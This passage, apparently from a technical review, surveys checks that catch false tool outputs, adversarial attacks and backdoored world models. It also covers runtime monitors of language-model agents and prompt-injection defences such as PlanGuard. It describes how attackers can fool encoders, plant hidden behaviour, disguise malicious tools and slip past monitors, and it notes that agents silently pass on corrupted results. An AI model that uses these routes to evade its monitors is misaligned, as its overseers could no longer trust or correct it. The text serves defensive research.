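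The threshold of five standard deviations may be less cautious than it sounds. If the reconstruction error followed a bell curve, about one healthy frame in 3.5 million would exceed it, but without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the only guarantee is at most one in 26. Because the memory is emptied, the test also checks only whether a frame resembles normal frames, not whether it follows from the previous one. A frozen camera that keeps sending the same clean image would probably pass.

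The longer version of the paper also tried rejecting frames using Bayesian surprise and using a classifier trained to recognise random noise. With three quarters of the frames corrupted by random noise, the classifier averaged a score of 572 and surprise averaged 242. Under glare, which the classifier had never seen, it averaged −578 and surprise averaged 100. Scores varied widely between runs, but they fit a familiar pattern in which a detector trained on one kind of corruption can work very well on that kind and fail on another.

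### What a large error can mean

A large error may mean that the input is corrupted, that the world has changed, or that the model was never accurate in this situation. All three happened in the quadcopter project. Flipped axes corrupted the input, the broomstick changed the aircraft's motion, and the model predicted vertical speed incorrectly.

The data alone can't always distinguish a real change in the environment from a corrupted input. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) defines a novelty as a permanent change in how the environment looks or behaves, as opposed to a one-off sensor error. One of its examples is a version of the game Freeway in which the cars become invisible but can still hit the player. The agent would receive the same images if the cars were normal and an attacker had erased them from the video.

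Their check avoids a hand-set threshold, since choosing one requires some idea of which anomalies will occur. It raises an alarm when

KL[*q*(*s* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *h*)] > KL[*q*(*s* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *h*₀)] − KL[*q*(*s* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *q*(*s* | *h*₀, *x*)],

where *h*₀ is an empty memory. The left side is the surprise. The right side is how much closer the model gets to its final estimate when it has the image alone than when it has neither image nor memory. In a well-trained model under normal conditions, memory predicts the state well, so the surprise stays below this limit. The drawback is that the designer can't choose the false-alarm rate and has to accept whatever rate the trained model produces.

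A harmless change can raise the same alarm as a dangerous one. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on normal runs of a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. They used the model's uncertainty about its next prediction as the alarm score. The score generally rose both when they removed the block's friction and when they painted the block orange. The new colour doesn't change how the block moves, though it may confuse an agent that has only seen a blue one.

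A prediction error is easier to interpret when the model is known to be weak at that kind of prediction. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap write in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that earlier world models could not accurately predict how objects interact in complex environments, and present a successor, Dreamer 4, that can. With an older model, a large error when a gripper touches a ball is weak evidence of corruption.

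A detector can also use examples of past failures. The one in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) sorts a robot's attempts to inspect a gauge into successes, known failures and anomalies. The robot can then respond to a known failure in a specific way, but an anomaly still needs investigation.

### Attacks on the world model itself

A learned world model is more exposed to adversarial inputs than a fixed rule, such as the rule that inflow minus outflow equals the change in volume. A false image can't change that rule, but it does pass through the learned model's encoder, a neural network that adversarial examples can fool.

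Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, studied attackers who know the whole model and can make small changes to its input images. One attack makes the model infer the wrong situation, and another changes what it predicts each action will do. They also proved that if the encoder produces the same internal state for images of two situations that lead to different outcomes, no predictor can be right about both. Training the encoder to resist small changes improved robustness in all four types of world model they tested.

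The choice of residual affects which attacks the check can detect. Suppose the tank is full, the model predicts that it is half full, and an attacker alters the camera image so that the encoder infers "half full". The surprise is then close to zero, but prediction error could still reveal the attack, because the altered image still looks like a full tank while the decoder produces an image of a half-full one. If the attacker suddenly made the encoder infer "empty" instead, the surprise would probably be large, because the model's prediction from memory would still be "half full".

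Attacks can also degrade the world model's predictions. *BadWorld* (2026) found that small changes to the input greatly worsened the output of world models that generate video. Poor predictions will usually raise the error and set off the alarm, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to stop the robot.

Weak tests can make a model look safer than it is. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) automated the search for damaging changes to an agent's observations. Across 26 Atari games, the attacks their search found reduced DreamerV3's normalised reward by 1.03 on average, compared with 0.45 for a random search over the same options. They did not measure how many of these attacks a surprise check would have caught.

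An attacker may also tamper with the world model before deployment. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) planted a hidden behaviour in an agent by manipulating the world model used to train it. A check that relied on the same model could hardly be trusted to find that behaviour. The paper suggests filtering the model's outputs and training both its encoder and predictor to resist attacks, but warns that greater robustness may reduce how much the model can represent.

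Using a separate model for the check reduces the risk. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Check-VLA, which checks a robot's planned actions against a world model trained separately and then frozen. Freezing the model prevents an attacker from gradually teaching it to accept false data. Separate training may not be enough if both models use the same encoder or recordings, because they can then make the same mistakes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards Safe World Models* about systems in which one model both predicts and acts.

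### Learned and hand-written models compared

A learned model can predict things for which nobody has usable equations, such as camera images, collisions between objects, and traffic. But it is reliable only in conditions similar to its training data. If the tank was never more than 8 metres full in the recordings, the model's predictions at 9 metres are a guess. Conservation of volume holds at any level, including when the tank is being overfilled, which is when the check has to work.

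Hand-written models are also easier to calibrate, since a Kalman filter's residual has a known variance, unlike a learned model's error. Ward and colleagues set their threshold from whole healthy runs, using the conformal method described earlier. They warn that the method's guarantee no longer strictly holds once hardware wears, sensors drift or operators change their habits. Retraining the model also changes its errors, so the threshold needs recalibrating each time.

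Ward and colleagues' method detected failures considerably better than purely statistical techniques did on recordings of real two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre. They acknowledge that classical methods are simpler, easier to interpret and less computationally demanding, but note that these methods assume steady conditions, independent noise and an accurate model of the robot, which are often missing in robotics.

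The biggest difference is how easily someone can audit the model. A reviewer can notice that the tank's equation leaves out the second outlet, but couldn't find such an omission by reading a neural network's weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a learned internal state may compress away a hazard or merge it with something harmless. They also contrast physics simulators, which can have explicit validity conditions, with learned ones, whose validity depends on their training data. A reviewer has to test a learned model on many examples, which may not include the important cases.

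Designers can often combine a learned model with a hand-written equation. A network could estimate the liquid level from a camera image of the tank, and the equation could then be used to check that estimate against the flow-meter readings. The network does only the step that nobody can write as an equation, and an engineer can check its estimates with a dipstick.

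## Writing checks for the outputs of software tools

Language models have read a great deal about shops, databases and bank accounts, so an agent can often judge for itself whether a tool's output is plausible, but it can't do so reliably.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this on question-answering agents. The researchers took runs that had ended in the right answer, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. They altered 3,175 runs across three models. Of the runs they judged, 87.5% still ended in the right answer. But in 54.8%, the agent answered correctly without ever acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong, so only about a third both reached the right answer and acknowledged the error. The agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence,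 but usually missed false evidence that was fluently written.

These agents could look the fact up again with a working tool, but an agent about to send money may not do that. Silent recovery is also a problem, because the operator never learns that a tool is broken. The results depended heavily on the model, with GPT-4.1 recovering in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%.

Earlier models did much worse on a simpler test. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems along with a broken calculator's answers, which had a wrong digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with using no calculator, because the models tended to copy the wrong answer and invent a justification for it. A short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model also reasoned step by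 step.

An agent can also notice a problem and still pass on a bad result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, looked at runs in which agents passed on a corrupted result from a code executor. Two Qwen reasoning models had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and the correct value in most of them. A check in ordinary code can stop the next action whatever the model concludes.

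### A world model made of records and rules

The tank's world model was an equation. For digital work, the model is a record of what is currently known, plus rules for what each call may change. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, built both parts into E-Ledger, a system for office workflows. Each of its rules has the form

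(action, current state, condition) → change in state.

For example, if an agent refunds *a* dollars on an order, and *a* is no more than the amount still refundable, the total refunded rises by *a* and the amount paid stays the same. It helps to write down what stays the same, because a refund that also changed the delivery address would be suspicious. In E-Ledger, the agent predicts the change before each call, and the system then computes the residual, which is the mismatch between the prediction and the tool's response.

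Programmers call such a rule a contract. In *Soteria* (2026), a contract consists of a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy before the call, and a postcondition, which relates the inputs to the output. *ToolGate* (2026) keeps a trusted record in which every fact has a name, a value and a type, and a tool output enters the record only after passing its checks. This also protects later checks, because a false balance in the record would make the next true balance look wrong, just as the tank's observer could settle on a false level.

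Other people can also change the data. If a colleague refunds part of the order while the agent is working, the agent's record is out of date even though every tool works. The record should include when and where the agent read each fact, and whether anyone else can change it.

Writing the rules takes most of the effort. *Contract2Tool* (2026) generates them automatically and then translates different wordings into a fixed vocabulary so that code can compare them. However, a tool's description may leave out side effects. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, assigning equipment to an employee also changes the equipment's priority, which makes a later transfer break company policy. The tool's response doesn't show the priority change.

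Their system looks for such hidden rules by forming a hypothesis from past runs and testing it in a fresh copy of the environment. In one case, its first hypothesis was that the software raised the recorded cost of items above $10,000. Tests with cheaper items showed that the threshold was wrong and that the software altered the cost when someone created the record. The researchers checked 54 learned facts against the real hidden workflows, and 49 were fully correct and five partly correct. On 20 test tasks with one language model, the agent safely completed 75% with the learned rules and 40% without them.

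### From cheap checks to costly ones

Some checks take microseconds and can run on every output, while others require a second company's records. Designers usually run the fast ones first. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) does this for an agent's final answers, using code where possible and a language model only for what remains. Its simplest check rejects an answer if none of the answer's main figures appears in any tool output. A correctly calculated total may not appear there either, so the system recalculates totals before rejecting an answer for this reason.

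**Type and range.** A refund amount should be a number with at most two decimal places, in a known currency, and no larger than the shop's largest order. This check catches an error page that arrives in place of data, and sometimes an amount given in cents instead of dollars. It misses any false value that looks ordinary, such as the tank's frozen reading of 4.0 metres.

**Match to the request.** The output should concern the order, customer and dates that the agent asked about. Comparing these fields catches an old reply about a different order, but not values attached to the wrong items within a reply. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) describes an agent that asks which store had the highest revenue. The tool returns the correct amount, $450,000, but attributes it to Store A instead of Store B. The amount is reasonable and the reply names a store, so the agent needs the underlying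 rows to find the mistake.

The bank-balance rule is a conservation rule, and so is the rule that stock on hand equals earlier stock plus deliveries minus sales. These rules can be exact, so the threshold can be as low as one cent. But both sides of the equation have to cover the same events, and a pending card payment may appear in one system and not the other.

Incomplete data can satisfy a conservation rule by accident. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tests, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported revenue of $32,000 when the true total was $48,750. Adding up the returned rows again gives the same $32,000. To detect the missing rows, the check needs a figure the cut-off did not affect, such as the number of rows in the full table.

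A check can compare each new output with earlier results, using rules for how each fact is allowed to change. For example, an order's date should never change, its delivery status should only move forward, and its price should change only if someone edits it. When a new value conflicts with an earlier one, the earlier value may be the false one.

After changing something, the agent can read it back to confirm the change. The tool's own message isn't sufficient because, as *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) explains, it can report success when the change never happened, or failure when it did. The check should be read-only so that it is safe to repeat.

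This check is harder when a system takes a while to show an update. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore gives the check three possible results: true, false and unknown. If the refund isn't visible yet, the result is unknown and the agent reads again later. If the result were false instead, the agent could send the refund twice. A check that is too loose may accept a half-finished change as complete.

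A second read also can't show that the change was allowed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied simulated airline customer service, where 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any tool raising an error. Some tools accepted any correctly formatted call, even one that airline policy prohibited. If an agent cancels a booking that it shouldn't, reading the booking back only confirms the cancellation, so a precondition has to block the call before it runs.

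**An independent source.** The check that takes the most resources is to get the same fact by a route that the same fault or attacker is unlikely to have corrupted. Asking again through the same route may not help. Tao and Yin gave agents a second attempt at 24 data-analysis tasks and ran that attempt twice per task. All 48 attempts succeeded when the evidence was clean, but none did when every relevant label in the evidence was still corrupted.

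### Checking a refund

Suppose an agent has to refund the rest of an order. The shop's record shows that the customer paid $120 and has already received $30 back. The refund tool reported a refundable amount of $120 before the $30 refund, and it now reports $210.

The shop sometimes keeps a fee for return postage, so the refundable amount can be less than the balance but never more:

refundable ≤ paid − already refunded = 120 − 30 = $90.

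The table shows how each check handles the false report of $210 and another of $85, which is harder to detect. In both cases the true amount is $90 because no postage fee applies to this order, and the tool repeats its false figure when the agent asks again.

| Check | Tool reports $210 | Tool reports $85 |
|---|---|---|
| Type and range | Passes: an ordinary amount for this shop | Passes |
| Match to the request | Passes: right order and currency | Passes |
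| Conservation | Alarm: $120 over the limit | Passes: below $90 |
| Earlier results | Alarm: rose from $120 after a refund | Passes: fell after a refund |
| Second read | Passes: $210 again | Passes: $85 again |
| Independent source | Alarm: card statement shows one $120 payment | Alarm: carrier's record shows no postage fee |

The $210 is over the limit by exactly the amount of the original payment. This suggests the tool counted the payment twice, since 120 + 120 − 30 = 210. But the customer may have paid twice, with the second payment missing from the shop's record. Both explanations give $210, so the agent shouldn't send $210 or assume that $90 is correct until it has seen the payment company's statement.

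The $85 passes every check that uses only the shop's own system, because the tool would report the same amount if a $5 fee applied. Reading the record back after the payment also fails to reveal that the customer is $5 short. The total refunded rises from $30 to $115 and the tool reports nothing left to refund, as the model predicts for an order with a fee.

The independent source also has to cover the fact being checked. The payment company's statement can show that the $210 is wrong, but for the $85 it only confirms that the shop still has $90 of the customer's money. To check whether the fee is real, the agent has to consult something like the carrier's record of who paid for the return label.

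A more precise model would help in some shops. If the shop never charged fees, the rule would be "equals $90" instead of "at most $90", and $85 would raise an alarm. In a shop that charges fees, the same rule would raise a false alarm on every order with a genuine fee. The tool could list the fee separately for the agent to compare with the shop's price list, but a false fee that matched the price list would still pass.

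### Testing the assumptions behind an action

A check can also start from the agent's next action, since every action assumes something about the environment. Running a script called reproduce.py, for example, assumes that the file exists in the current folder. The agent may have based this assumption on an out-of-date listing or made it up, but either way code can look for the file before running the command.

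*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for agents that fix bugs in Python programs. The check lists what must be true for a proposed command or piece of code to run, then tests each assumption against the live environment without changing anything. In one example, an agent's code would import `DVC` from the package `dvc`. StateMirror finds that the package exists but contains nothing called `DVC`, and warns the agent before the code runs. When StateMirror can't establish whether an assumption holds, it lets the action through.

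The researchers studied 4,398 recorded runs and found that 44% contained at least one call based on a false assumption. More than 85% of these calls involved files or Python names, which are easy to look up. They also tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions that people had labelled. It found 1,011 of the 1,401 actions with false assumptions, or 72%, and wrongly flagged 64 of the other 1,107, so 94% of its warnings were correct.

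More than half the actions in that test were invalid, which makes it easier for a warning to be right. Invalid actions were much rarer in live use, but the warnings were still reliable. StateMirror issued warnings for 50 of 3,829 actions, and 46 of those 50 failed immediately when the agent ran them. At most four of the warnings were false alarms, or about one per thousand actions.

Looking up assumptions in the live environment is essential to StateMirror. A version that flagged every assumption without looking it up caught 98% of the invalid actions but also flagged 90% of the valid ones. The best of three language models used as judges caught 53% of the invalid actions and typically took about 18 seconds per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. The judges saw only a summary of the environment and had to guess the rest.

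Of StateMirror's 390 misses, about three quarters came from failing to work out what an action assumed or which code it would run, and only 13 came from the lookup. It missed more in runs that eventually succeeded, where it found 53% of the false assumptions, partly because many depended on things that existed only while the program was running. In 79 tasks where it blocked an action, the agents finished 16% faster on average than without it but solved 48 tasks, the same number as without it.

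Some actions have a built-in check. For example, an edit that replaces one specified piece of text with another can't proceed if the original text is missing. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) found that such edits fail cleanly, while edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of files when the numbering was off by one.

Testing assumptions catches a false report only if the report leads to an action that can't work. The $85 refund would pass, because the order exists and has enough money left on it.

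### Predicting the output before the call

For tools that have no hand-written rules, the designer could ask a language model to predict the output and then compare the prediction with the actual output. The prediction has to come first, because a model that has already seen a wrong answer may invent reasons for it, as the broken-calculator tests showed.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) measured how well language models make such predictions in five text-based environments. It compared seven models given only instructions or a few examples with two smaller models that the researchers trained on recorded interactions. The table shows how often one model of each kind predicted the next response exactly.

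| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0% | 0% | 49% |

None of the seven untrained models predicted any tool output exactly. Training on 160,000 examples raised exact-match accuracy to about 49%, and accuracy was still improving with more data. At that accuracy, a check that required an exact match would raise a false alarm on about half of all correct tool outputs.

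Exact matching is a harsh standard, because two differently worded responses can mean the same thing. The seven models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But no model, however capable, can determine a customer's balance if only the database contains it.

Predictions improve when the model starts from real data. GPT-4o planned purchases inside the trained model of the online shop, and the researchers tried those plans in the real environment. The plans succeeded only 56% as often as GPT-4o did when it worked there directly. When the simulation started from real search results, the figure was nearly 100%. This suggests using a language model to predict what follows from facts already in the record, rather than to predict the facts themselves.

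Predicting whether a call will succeed is easier. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this for its own function calls. It was right 93.6% of the time, compared with about 71% for always guessing the more common result. Such a predictor could flag a reported success when it had predicted a failure, but it couldn't distinguish $210 from $85 or $90, since all three are successful responses.

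### What a text residual can mean

The tank's residual was measured in metres, and a larger residual meant a larger disagreement, but the difference between two texts has no such unit. Suppose the model predicts "Order 4471 has 90.00 USD left to refund". The false output "Order 4471 has 210.00 USD left to refund" shares seven of its eight words with the prediction, while the correct output "You may still return $90.00 to the customer" shares only one. A check that counted matching words would accept the false output and flag the correct one.

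Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues found that a standard measure of similarity in meaning could stay high even when a prediction was functionally wrong. For a refund, the amount matters far more than the rest of the sentence, but a general similarity measure doesn't account for that.

As with camera images, a large residual can come from false data, a real change, or an inaccurate model. Some tools routinely produce large residuals. For example, a news search should often return results that the model did not predict. Each tool therefore needs its own threshold, and for some tools the threshold will be too high for the check to be useful. A small residual is weak evidence that the output is true, especially when the tool uses a language model that may make the same prediction.

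It is usually better to have the language model predict particular fields, or limits on them, and have code compare these with the tool's output. Before calling the refund tool, the model could read the record and predict "same order, US dollars, no more than $90". The residual is then zero if the amount is within the limit, and otherwise the number of dollars over it. For the false report of $210, the residual is $120. The model can still misread the record or apply the wrong rule, so its predictions need testing on correct outputs before anyone relies on the alarms.

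## What checks have caught in tests on language-model agents

The checks described so far are either statistical, like the CUSUM on the tank's residuals, or fixed rules, like the limit on a refund. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares both kinds on language-model agents. The study covers 2,823 runs by three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were simple, such as looking up information and adding figures, and 770 of the runs used real tools. Dubey caused most of the faults on purpose, for example by having a tool return the wrong document.

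### A monitor trained on healthy runs

Dubey's statistical monitor works much like a check based on a learned world model. At each step it records between 43 and 60 numbers about the agent. Some encode the text, some measure how uncertain the model was about its words, and the rest describe the action, such as how long it took and whether it failed. A neural network trained only on healthy runs predicts these numbers for the next step. Each squared error is divided by the normal error for that number, and the largest result is the residual. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) then adds up the residuals over time.

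The network's internal connections are random and never change. Training fits only the final layer, which takes 1.7 seconds, and the monitor then scores each step in about 0.2 milliseconds. This takes far less computation than having a second language model read everything.

The monitor keeps a separate CUSUM for the text, the uncertainty and the actions, and raises an alarm when the highest of the three crosses the threshold. Averaging them would dilute a change confined to the four uncertainty numbers, just as averaging hid single-variable faults in the quadcopter. In simulation, using separate CUSUMs and taking the highest mattered more than the choice of network. Dubey sets the threshold from the highest value in each healthy run, so the false-alarm rate is measured per run.

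The table gives the range of detection rates across the sets of runs that contained each fault.

| Injected fault | Runs in which the monitor detected it |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to more | 17–100% |
| The agent's goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| A tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |
| A tool returns badly formatted data | 5–50% |

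The last two rows matter most for a plausibility check because in those cases the input is wrong but the agent may still behave normally. Dubey added nine measurements of the content, such as whether a result resembled the query and whether its format was valid, and this raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%. Detection improved only where the corruption had changed the text of the tool's result.

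The monitor also needs time to gather evidence. Compared with a simpler method that judges each step separately, it detected 9 percentage points more of the failures when a run ended within three steps of the fault and 40 points more when at least nine steps remained.

### Fixed checks on the same runs

Dubey's fixed checks need no threshold and no healthy runs for calibration. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. A completeness check confirms that the agent made every call the task required.

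The table compares the checks with the monitor on the same runs. Temperature is a setting that makes a model's word choices more random.

| | Fixed checks | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, low temperature | 60% (96% with completeness) | 54% |
| False alarms, low temperature | 0 of 63 healthy runs | 11 of 63 |
| Failures caught, high temperature | 65% (96% with completeness) | 40% |
| False alarms, high temperature | 0 of 38 healthy runs | 6 of 38 |

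Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in the low-temperature runs, so results on those runs overstate how well the checks work. A fairer test applied the unchanged checks to 120 runs collected afterwards. They caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the completeness check added, and again raised no false alarms, this time on 64 healthy runs. With so few healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%.

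The same checks worked on another model, Llama 3.1 8B, where they caught all 110 failures and passed all ten successes. But an agent that fails simple tasks this often is much weaker than current ones, whose mistakes may be harder to catch.

These two checks are good at finding the agent's own mistakes, such as bad arithmetic, invented figures and skipped calls. They are much less useful against false inputs, because recomputing a total from false data gives the same false total, as happened with the incomplete sales table.

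A third check does test the inputs, by comparing each tool result with the forms the tool can return, much like the type check in the previous section. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 0.2%. It caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context and 44% of those in which the agent was looping, but none of the runs with other injected faults. Of its 218 alarms, 215 came within one step of the fault.

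### Where the monitor failed

The monitor did very badly when Dubey moved it from one model to another. The measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy run. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would get 0.5.

A monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.527 on Llama 3.1 8B and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, although the tasks, tools and planned faults were the same. After recalibration on healthy runs from the Llama model, its AUROC was 0.885. An operator who upgrades an agent's model will therefore probably need to collect healthy runs again. The fixed checks didn't have this problem because the correct total is the same whichever model computes it.

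A monitor with a decent AUROC can still miss most failures. On 1,882 runs recorded by another project, the monitor's AUROC was 0.745, but it detected only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first mistake, which gave the CUSUM little time to build up.

Faults that nobody injected were even harder to detect. In 30 ordinary runs at high temperature, the agents failed 11 times. Seven runs stopped without an answer, three contained invented counts, and one mixed in unrelated search results. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. Even after calibration on runs at the same temperature, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A five-line program that checked whether the agent had given a final answer caught all seven silent stops with no false alarms. Eleven failures are too few to estimate a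 detection rate, but they suggest that tests with injected faults can overstate how well a monitor works.

The checks also missed slow changes. When an agent's goal drifts a little at each step, each step is predictable from the one before, so the residuals stay small. The tank's observer had the same weakness when its estimate followed a false level. Dubey found that only a measure of the run's overall consistency responded to slow drift, and only weakly. None of these measurements detected a false number in the correct format, and Dubey concludes that detecting one requires an outside reference.

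A second language model used as a judge also misses failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55% of failures in a labelled sample and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. It found all 21 cases of a changed goal but only 18% of those with corrupted context. The monitor caught every case of corrupted context on the same set of runs, so using both could catch more failures than using the judge alone.

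### Tools that behave well before they do harm

A monitor that flags a tool only after it misbehaves may give its first warning too late. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that return ordinary results while an agent tries them out and do harm only later, when the agent makes a call that matters. The agent can't inspect the tool's code, so it must decide from experience whether to trust it.

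The researchers' benchmark has 1,970 cases, adapted from five existing collections of agent tasks. In each case, the agent makes three trial calls and then proposes a final one, which a detector must accept or reject. The researchers paired malicious cases with harmless ones that had the same task and outward interface. Two people reviewed the pairs independently, and the team repaired or removed those that failed.

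The researchers' own detector first summarises the trial calls, for example by counting warnings and cases where the tool returned a different object from the one requested. Such a mismatch is a simple residual. The detector then adds the details of the final call, and a language model trained on labelled cases turns the combined information into a risk score.

| Detector | Malicious calls accepted | Normal calls rejected |
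|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer, Mistral 7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Learned scorer, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| Simple word-based classifier, same summary | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge, same summary | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| ToolShield and GuardAgent, two existing defences | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 had the same information as the learned scorers but no training on labelled cases. It stopped most malicious calls, but only because it rejected most calls of any kind. The two existing defences accepted every call because they were designed for more obvious attacks.

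Much of the useful information came from the trial calls. When the Llama scorer was given only the final call, it accepted just 4.5% of malicious calls but also rejected 89% of normal ones. Three trial calls may be close to the minimum needed. In a smaller test on unfamiliar tools, a GPT-5.4 judge given only the trial calls accepted everything after one or two. After three, it blocked 56% of malicious calls and rejected 29% of normal ones. The best overall results came after six.

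The Mistral scorer's results are less reliable than they look. It made no mistakes in two of the five test groups but did much worse in others. On 9,216 cases with unfamiliar tools, from two other collections, it accepted only 2.4% of malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of normal ones. An agent would especially want to check calls to new tools, and rejecting a quarter of legitimate requests would make many agents impractical. Even if the scorer rejected only 5% of normal calls, about 2% of its rejections would be correct if one call in 1,000 were malicious.

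The cases were also constructed, so the scorer may have learned patterns specific to how they were made. In the training data, warnings and mismatched objects tended to indicate a benign tool, because the malicious tools lacked ordinary glitches. An attacker who knew this could add a few glitches to make a malicious tool look benign.

### Checking the agent's actions instead of its inputs

In the first section, a check on the data missed an instruction to open the tank's drain valve, hidden in a maintenance log whose figures were correct. A check on the agent's actions could catch it, because reading a log doesn't require opening a valve. The comparison works as before, except that the model now predicts what the agent should do.

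Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, make that prediction from the user's request alone. Their system works in four steps:

1. A separate language model reads the request and the list of available tools, and writes down which calls the task should need. It never sees web pages, emails or tool outputs, so text hidden in them can't affect the plan.
2. The system intercepts each call that the agent proposes.
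3. It accepts an exact match with the plan and blocks any tool that isn't in the plan.
4. If the tool is in the plan but the details differ, another language model decides whether the difference is harmless.

The last step is there because two models rarely write everything the same way. If the plan gives a date as "last_week" and the agent writes "lastweek", a strict comparison would block a valid call.

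Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a public benchmark of hidden instructions. They told the unprotected agent to obey any command in a tool's output, so that its refusals wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and never with it. Strict matching alone also stopped every attack, but it raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the language model in step 4 reduced the overall false-alarm rate to 1.49%.

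The zero depends partly on which attacks were tested. An attacker who knows about PlanGuard can't reach the planner but might influence the model in step 4, which reads the details of the call and the agent's stated reasoning. Gong and Deng argue that such an attack would be difficult because a date or an account number leaves little room for persuasive text, but they didn't test this, and the body of an email leaves much more room.

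PlanGuard doesn't solve the problem of false data. In the earlier refund example, the plan would include a call to the refund tool but couldn't specify the amount, which comes from the shop's records. If a tool falsely reports $210 instead of $90, refunding $210 still matches the plan. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limitation with the request "Pay the bill in the email", where the planner can approve a payment but can't verify its details.

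A hidden instruction makes the agent depart from its task, while false data can make it do harm by carrying out the task correctly. *MetaPI* (2026) points out that a forged delivery address can pass through defences that teach models to separate instructions from data, because it passes as ordinary data that the task needs. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, even against an agent with no added defence, and the researchers measured false data separately. The instructions came from an existing set, so the figure may not hold for new ones.

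Fixed plans are also weak because the right next step often depends on what the agent has just found. *ActGuard* (2026) therefore has the agent predict only which tools would be plausible at the next step. A call to a different tool isn't blocked automatically, but the mismatch becomes evidence for an audit.

A check can also base its predictions on past runs. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learned from normal runs which tools an agent calls, in what order and under what conditions. One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. Calling a department before analysing the symptoms breaks the usual order. Sending someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department breaks a learned condition, even if the order is normal. This kind of check can catch some false tool outputs, but only if they lead to an action that doesn't fit the rest of the run.

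With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the method caught 289 of 300 abnormal runs in the hospital scenario, compared with 233 for the same model without the learned rules. The published precision and accuracy imply that about 10 of 300 normal runs also raised an alarm. Half the runs in this test were abnormal. If abnormal runs were rare, most alarms would be false even at this rate. With a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, more than a third of normal runs raised an alarm. In a separate exercise at a technology company, the method found 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that an internal team had created.

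### What a fair test needs

A test should include harmless changes that resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise a check can score well by reacting to anything new. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a database record changes between the moment an agent reads it and the moment it acts. For example, an agent might be about to publish a data set that has passed validation. Publishing is still safe if someone has since added an audit note, but not if someone has withdrawn the validation. Both changes give the record a new version number.

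A check that compared version numbers stopped every unsafe action but also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. A more precise check, which tested relevant conditions such as whether the validation still held, stopped the same unsafe actions and blocked none of the safe ones. This difference would not have shown up if the test had left out harmless changes. However, the more precise check relied on a list of conditions, and it missed all five hazards that the researchers added outside that list.

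The closest comparison for a run with false data is the same run with the true value. Tao and Yin create the false data by running the real tool, then changing one part of its result while keeping the format and the success message. They save the true result for comparison but never show it to the agent. A check that raises an alarm on both versions has detected something about the task, such as an unusually large order, rather than the false value.

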